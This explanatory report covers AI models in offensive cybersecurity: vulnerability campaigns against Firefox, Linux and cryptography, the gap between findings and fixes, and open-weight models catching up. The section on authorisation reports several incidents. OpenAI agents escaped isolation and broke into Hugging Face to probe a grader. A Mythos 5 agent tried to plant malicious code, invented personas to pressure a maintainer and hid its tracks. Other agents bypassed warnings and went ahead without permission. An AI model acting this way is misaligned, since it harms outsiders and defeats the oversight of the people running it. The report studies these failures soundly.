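Garrity also doubts Anthropic's more recent claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, because another 2,096 reported findings have no confirmed fix yet, and a maintainer can usually dismiss a bad report faster than repair a real flaw. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up about 10% of the three groups combined, close to the share expected if Anthropic's figure is right, although that share could rise as maintainers work through the rest.

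Accuracy can also vary between projects. Of Mythos's five findings in curl, a widely used download tool, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

### Firefox

Anthropic says Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla can judge reports about its own code, and in its advisory for Firefox 150 it credits seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" with reporting a high-impact memory flaw (Mozilla, 2026).

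Counting the entries in an advisory is a poor way to check a total like 271. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group memory flaws it found internally under a single catalogue number (a CVE), but now publishes a separate advisory for each one. The number of advisories could therefore rise even if the number of flaws stayed the same. Software makers also don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

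OpenAI reported its own Firefox results in November, when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), the model helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, Mozilla assigned the severity ratings and began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought.

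Bot Mutiny cites another outlet's report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 159. That credit would confirm that OpenAI reported real flaws, but the total of 81 comes from OpenAI. The total doesn't show how accurate the model is, because it leaves out any reports that Mozilla rejected or rated lower. It also doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is worse than Mythos Preview, because the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 were not all high-severity and Mozilla had fixed them before OpenAI's search.

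### The Linux kernel

OpenAI's largest published campaign looked for flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. An attacker would need access to the machine first, so these flaws would be used partway through an operation. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated system that validated 948 such flaws and generated patches for them in one run, at a computing cost of $1.2 million.

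OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language account of the campaign, reports that AI agents narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code. OpenAI's system confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities there and produced working exploits that gave full control for 948 of them, or 55%. Another 291 led to exploits that leaked information. OpenAI tested the exploits on typical versions of Linux with several standard protections switched on.

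The results were much weaker in the locked-down set-up that Google uses for its kernelCTF competition, where only 21 of the 948 exploits for full control (about 2%) worked. Human researchers were not far ahead, with 26 successful exploits of this kind in the competition in 2026. OpenAI spent about $1,280 per working exploit, compared with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for similar exploits at hacking contests. If only the 21 that worked in Google's set-up counted, the cost would be about $58,000 each.

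Accounts differ on which model OpenAI used. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI credited GPT-6 Cyber with 948 exploits, compared with 166 by GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research set-up. OpenNET attributes the costs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's summary of the run mentions only "our cyber model". The figures show what OpenAI's system can do but are uncertain evidence of how much GPT-6 Cyber improved on its predecessors.

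The number of flaws repaired is less clear than the number exploited. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to Linux developers, with suggested fixes. Even if these two groups didn't overlap, they would cover only about 620 of the 948 flaws. A generated patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it, so the headline phrase "found and patched" overstates what OpenAI reported.

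One heading in OpenAI's report reads "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities", but Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Both could be accurate, because people can work quickly and still fall behind. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) covers a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows a steep rise in catalogued flaws. He shared it in September, before OpenAI published its results, so the strain predates those results.

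The Linux results also suggest that exploiting flaws has become cheaper relative to finding them. In earlier work on Firefox, Anthropic found that finding flaws with Opus 4.6 cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them, and the model's few exploits worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. The two campaigns had different targets, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of improvement.

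OpenAI says its researchers used its restricted models to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape the engine's sandbox. GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models also helped develop and test exploits for a critical flaw in the Brotli compression library that could let an attacker run code remotely in affected programs. InternetUA reports that agents based on these models broke out of isolated virtual machines in authorised tests of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

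### Breaking cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics of encryption and digital signatures, so correcting a program's code doesn't remove them. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which reported an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

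The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published, which is strong outside support for the result. The attack endangered no users because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it removed a weak candidate before anyone depended on it.

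On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

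The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. CyberScoop concluded in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) that a cryptographic catastrophe does not seem imminent.

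The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts two official warnings from 2 December that seemed to disagree. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the US government, wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is mainly to secrets that must be kept for years, since an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. This is only one possible explanation, which the agencies have not confirmed.

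The findings are hard to check because the methods have been withheld, and independent academics can't yet examine the evidence. The best outside confirmation comes from Britain's NCSC, which said after a US briefing that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

There is a good case for secrecy here. Software makers can often fix an ordinary flaw in weeks, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm across the internet takes years. Even the name of the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look. But secrecy makes it harder for organisations that can replace only part of their old cryptography this year to decide where to start.

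### Use by governments

Little has been published about how governments use restricted models. Most of it concerns governments testing models, advising on access and receiving warnings. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it did not say whether any US agency was using Mythos Preview for its own operations. The published accounts of Glasswing and GPT-6 Cyber describe no case in which an intelligence service, military or police force used a restricted model to break into a system. Governments normally keep such operations secret, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

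The published rules rule out most espionage. Under Daybreak's ban on unauthorised testing, a defence ministry could test its own network but could not secretly enter another country's, even if domestic law allowed it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a police search under a warrant, because a court has given permission but the system's owner has not.

OpenAI also says that both Daybreak tiers have safeguards against help that could compromise industrial controls or cause life-threatening disruption. These would rule out help with many acts of military sabotage, but they are terms of the general programmes, and a separate government contract could set different ones. The December statement also leaves open whether intelligence agencies may use the cryptographic weaknesses while everyone else replaces the affected systems.

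### From a finding to a fix

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to check that it is real and judge how serious it is, a step called triage. The finder then tells the maintainers privately, and they write, test and release a patch, which users must then install. By long-standing convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

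Restricted models have sped up finding flaws far more than reporting or patching them. As of May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. High- or critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

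| Campaign | Flaws reported by the developer | Who checked | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing members' own software, May | More than 10,000 high or critical | The members | No overall total given |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, May | 23,019, of all severities | Security firms reviewed 1,752 | 75 of 530 reported high or critical flaws |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, about September | 26,153, of all severities | Reviewers and maintainers, for a small share | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
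| Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview | 271 | Mozilla | 271 |
| Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 high-severity | Mozilla, according to OpenAI | Fixes under way in November |
| Linux kernel | 1,724, with 948 exploited for full control | OpenAI's automated tests | Patches generated for 948 |

The 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger are only 0.8% of the 26,153 findings, but most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,500 that had been reported, withdrawn or fixed, 8% were fixed, or nearly 17% using the dashboard's figure of 421 fixes. Garrity could not reconcile the two counts of fixes. Anthropic's May figures probably missed some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

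Businesses have fixed their own code faster than open-source projects have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a general-release model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These customers could change the code themselves, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and private coordination. This suggests that writing a patch is often easier than getting the right people to review and accept it.

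Developers are trying to take over more of that work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes having engineers review findings before maintainers receive them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) emphasizes automating the patching process from start to finish, and many Glasswing members already use Mythos Preview to write patches. These measures save maintainers effort, but they still have to decide whether a suggested change is safe in a program that other people depend on.

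### Can finding flaws faster help attackers?

Anthropic warns of new risks while models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. A patch shows attackers what was wrong, and they can use that to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can use Firefox patches this way, according to a Russian-language report, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026).

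The main reply is that the flaws exist whether or not defenders look for them, and attackers can look too. Some evidence suggests that different people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were already under discussion. These examples involve maintainers and researchers, but criminals with similar tools could find the same flaws.

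A simple comparison shows what the answer depends on. Suppose attackers would find and exploit a share *s* of the flaws by themselves, with every machine exposed. If defenders release patches for all the flaws, attackers turn a share *e* of the patches into exploits, at a time when a share *u* of machines still lacks the update. Releasing the patches reduces exposure if

*e* × *u* < *s*.

With invented values of 20% for *e* and 5% for *s*, patching helps if 10% of machines are late (2% is less than 5%) but increases exposure if 40% are late (8% is more than 5%). This comparison covers only the first wave of attacks, and patching looks better over a longer period because an installed fix removes the flaw permanently, while an undiscovered flaw stays available to attackers. If criminals had better models, both *e* and *s* would rise, so better models don't automatically strengthen either side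 of the argument.

Installing fixes faster helps, and defenders have some control over how quickly that happens. Mozilla has released Firefox updates more often since September, and it restricts access to the details of fixed security bugs until most users have the update. A Linux fix often has to pass through the companies that package the kernel for servers, phones and other equipment before it reaches users. Some old devices never get updates, so attackers can learn about a flaw from the published patch while the owners have no fix to install.

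## Do models given offensive tasks stay within their authorisation?

Vetting can establish who is using a model and which systems they may attack, but not what the model will do once it starts work. A penetration tester may want a model to break into only one company's network. If the model finds no way in, it may try to go through a supplier, an employee or a public website that the client has no right to offer as a target. Twice in July 2026, models working on hard offensive tasks attacked real outsiders without authorisation.

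### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on tasks from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. It meant to give the agents no outside connection except an internal service that supplied software packages. Some of the agents got out through OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face.

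OpenAI later gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

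The agents were trying to get a passing score more than to take Hugging Face's data. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit with the assigned flaw, and the instructions allowed no other route. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated grader to reject those flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers, which fits this motive better than a plan to steal an answer key.

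More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help the other agents. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

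The counts are more reliable than the account of motives. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the great majority of the activity. But there was too much text for them to read themselves, so they relied on Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

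OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on the platform's servers, and disclosed it the next day. The company then paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The pause lasted longer for some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

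OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the break-in. This is more reassuring about ordinary customers' use of Sol than about restricted-access models, because developers remove some of those safeguards for vetted users.

### AISI's test on the live internet

Later in July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges using 122 attempts by seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately connected the agents to the live internet so that they could download tools. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The investigation found 19 out-of-scope actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

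Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and after someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

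The evidence that either developer's models keep to their scope better is weak. Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, while Mythos 5's came from nine of its 43. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, so its behaviour could have spread to several runs. By contrast, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) noted that Sol had attempted to cheat more often than Mythos Preview in AISI's earlier closed tests.

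AISI's set-up was partly responsible. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. But the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

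It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the Mythos 5 agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test scenario. AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Such a mistake would change how we should interpret the agent's behaviour, but it would not have protected the maintainer or the project's users.

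AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. They are probably closer to what vetted users get than to what the public gets, since Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for approved defenders. Many of the agents in both incidents had a task that was impossible or seemed to be. Penetration testers often face the same situation when a client's defences are good, and a human tester would report that the defences had held.

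### The honeypot tests

After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether a model would abandon a hard target for an easier, forbidden one. It chose some of the most difficult ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag as a decoy, or honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching the second flag still took substantial effort, about as much as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks.

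Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the honeypots in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned tasks, so success at them does not explain why it left the easier honeypots alone.

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots designed to resemble this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other training tasks. The result therefore suggests that what Astra learned there carried over to an unfamiliar situation. However, the test covers only two planted services and one kind of task, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other kinds of task.

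A model that commits no violations in a test may also still commit some in use. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in the same test, so the test must have included at least 400 runs. If Astra made no attacks in 400 independent runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 0.7%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

In November, OpenAI reported how its specialised cyber models did on a later version of the test. GPT-5.6-Cyber pursued the forbidden targets in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when it also had the instructions it receives in actual use.

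These figures may not be comparable with September's. At face value, GPT-5.6-Cyber was ten times less likely than Sol to attack a honeypot, even though OpenAI had trained it to refuse less. That could be true, but a change in the test could produce the same pattern. OpenAI picked very hard tasks for the September version, and if the later version included more solvable ones, the models would have had less reason to look elsewhere. The rates also depend on how far a model must go before its behaviour counts as an attack. Even for Sol, OpenAI has published rates of 56% and 55.4%, and its launch table for Astra gives Sol's rate as 48.2%.

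Comparisons within one version are more reliable. The 0.07% could be a single run out of about 1,400. If so, GPT-6 Cyber's true rate could be up to about 0.4%, which is still less than a tenth of GPT-5.6-Cyber's. The drop from 0.07% to zero could also be a difference of one run, so it is very weak evidence that the added instructions helped.

### Astra's violations in other tests

Astra did worse when AISI simulated conditions like those of its July incident, in a test described in OpenAI's system card. Astra had to solve a difficult cyber task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not reach any real system.

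Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code for open-source projects and creating fake identities to deceive developers, much as Mythos 5 had done. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

Clearer instructions cut the violation rate by a factor of about 30 with almost no downside, so vetted users have good reason to spell out what is off limits. The problem remains for anyone who runs many agents, because at 0.4% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 200 independent runs is about 55%.

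In a group of runs especially likely to produce violations, Astra always considered its authorised scope in its written reasoning but often exceeded it. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the messages as automated.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for contrasting Astra's perfect honeypot result with Sol's but omitting these findings. OpenAI published them in the system card, but a customer who read only the announcement would get too favourable an impression of Astra.

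OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement, but some failures remain. OpenAI built two of these tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a separate model reviewed risky commands, and Astra never tried to get around a rejection. In the other, Astra met a warning or an access error, usually in a low-stakes setting, and looked for a way around it in 19% of runs.

| Test, without the usual product safeguards | Earlier model | Newer model |
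|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, September version | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Honeypots, later version | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| Getting around a reviewer's rejection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Getting around a warning or access error | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Simulated cyber task, internet use not mentioned | Not reported | GPT-6 Astra: 12% |
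| Simulated cyber task, internet use ruled out | Not reported | GPT-6 Astra: 0.4% |

Violations also occur in ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases with Astra and 73 with Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra's rate of about 0.06% is low, but most coding tasks give a model much less reason to break into something than a penetration test does.

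### Training, monitoring and containment

OpenAI treats training as the main remedy and monitoring as a second layer. The monitor that can interrupt Astra's tasks checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions, both inside the company and for customers.

Good training prevents a violation before it starts, which matters when the first step is already harmful, such as sending malicious code to a stranger. A trained model can also use everything the user has said about the scope. A monitor may have trouble judging an action if the agreement with the client isn't in the conversation.

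Monitoring is useful because training is incomplete, as Astra's 12% shows. It can also catch problems in real work that no test anticipated. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert about three days after the out-of-scope behaviour began, and AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It is now adding monitoring that watches evaluations in real time and can block out-of-scope actions.

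OpenAI's tests indicate that monitoring can usually recognise highly destructive actions from what the model does, but subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Monitoring is probably better suited to detecting attacks on outsiders' computers, which leave a visible series of actions, than to detecting deliberate underperformance.

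Containment limits what the model can reach, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. A penetration tester could let an agent connect only to the client's machines, and Anthropic requires controls on outgoing traffic for its Red Team Access tier. AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges and will require a reason for granting internet access. These limits make some tests less realistic, because human attackers use the internet freely.

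Containment can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate reached Hugging Face. Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For now, it is sensible to use all three measures, with the tightest network limits the job allows. Training has improved quickly, but a model that goes out of scope in even 0.4% of runs should not have an unrestricted connection to other people's systems.

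### Would Astra behave as well outside a test?

The evidence that training works comes largely from tests, and models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because testing lasted only three days.

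OpenAI tried to check for this effect in its simulation of staff tasks, where Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Openly expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the check can't rule out suspicions that the models never wrote down.

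The honeypot result is open to a similar doubt. Much of what Astra wrote about the test concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that suspects this may leave the honeypot alone because it gives up sooner, and that reason would not apply on a client's real network.

Evaluation awareness could also make Astra look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger to real ones. AISI is running further experiments to test this.

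But a model can be wrong about whether a target is simulated. In earlier incidents, models from other developers stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their authorised scope. Even if Astra attacks only targets it judges to be simulated, outsiders are safe only if it can reliably recognise real ones.

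## What do restrictions achieve when attackers can use other models?

Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict only their own models. If Claude Fable refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may download an open-weight model or pay to use someone else's account for a closed model. How much the restrictions achieve therefore depends on how far the alternatives lag behind and on what defenders do in the meantime.

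### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

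AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up in December.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
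| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer ranges | Level with Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months, or 5 until anyone could download it |

The 4-to-7-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a model that was 7 months older and had not been among the strongest in cybersecurity, so its lag there must be longer than 7 months. AISI gives less weight to range results like this one because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular skill or can't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

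A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched February's closed models on the short tasks, but since February, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had ever recorded.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, the American models exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their own choosing, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

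Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. Kimi K3's lag is longer when measured by the average number of steps, because its 17 is closest to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open-weight models trail mainly in reliability over long operations and less in basic security knowledge.

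On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". The three new ranges have stronger protections than The Last Ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the two are equally capable, but the open-weight model clearly can complete such an attack.

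Neither model finished Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had solved in every completed run. Astra came out on 3 September, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the closed models' latest jumps.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

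### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Classifiers and account bans work on a closed model because it runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls. When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close.

Refusals are trained into the model, so they come with the download. But AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies or make users replace them with a safer version.

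So far, attackers have had few effective safeguards to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, although the institute had neither modified nor jailbroken it. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

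A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor them. This gives it some control over attackers who lack the hardware to run the model themselves, but those attackers can move to a less careful host.

### The forecasts of spring 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. Later that month, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). They also called for a response from the whole of society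 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

Moonshot reached this capability slightly before the period Anthropic had forecast. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and the weights in November, and the model matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's forecast was about "many" companies, so it could still prove right or even too early. But defenders need to plan for the first capable model that anyone can download, because one is enough to supply every attacker. Applying AISI's lag to Mythos Preview's April announcement would have given a date between August and November, which was closer to what happened.

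### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers were misusing closed models long before open-weight ones reached this level. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, these users used AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The analysis includes only cases with enough detail to study, so it doesn't show how common such misuse is.

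The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The company's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

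Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen passwords to move further into a network, and taking data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

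The percentage describes the effort that went into running the attacks. It doesn't measure the importance of each decision or include the work of building the software that coordinated Claude's work. The campaign could not have gone ahead as it did without the human approvals, however little time they took.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed that passwords worked when they didn't, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

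The attackers had deceived Claude by posing as security professionals and giving it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers. The safeguards failed to prevent the first intrusions but cut off the group's use of Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen or stopped the activity.

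Some security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account when it appeared. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an attack, so outsiders could not check the account against their own records. Sceptics also doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated its legitimate users. They questioned how new the campaign was, since it relied mostly on familiar open-source tools.

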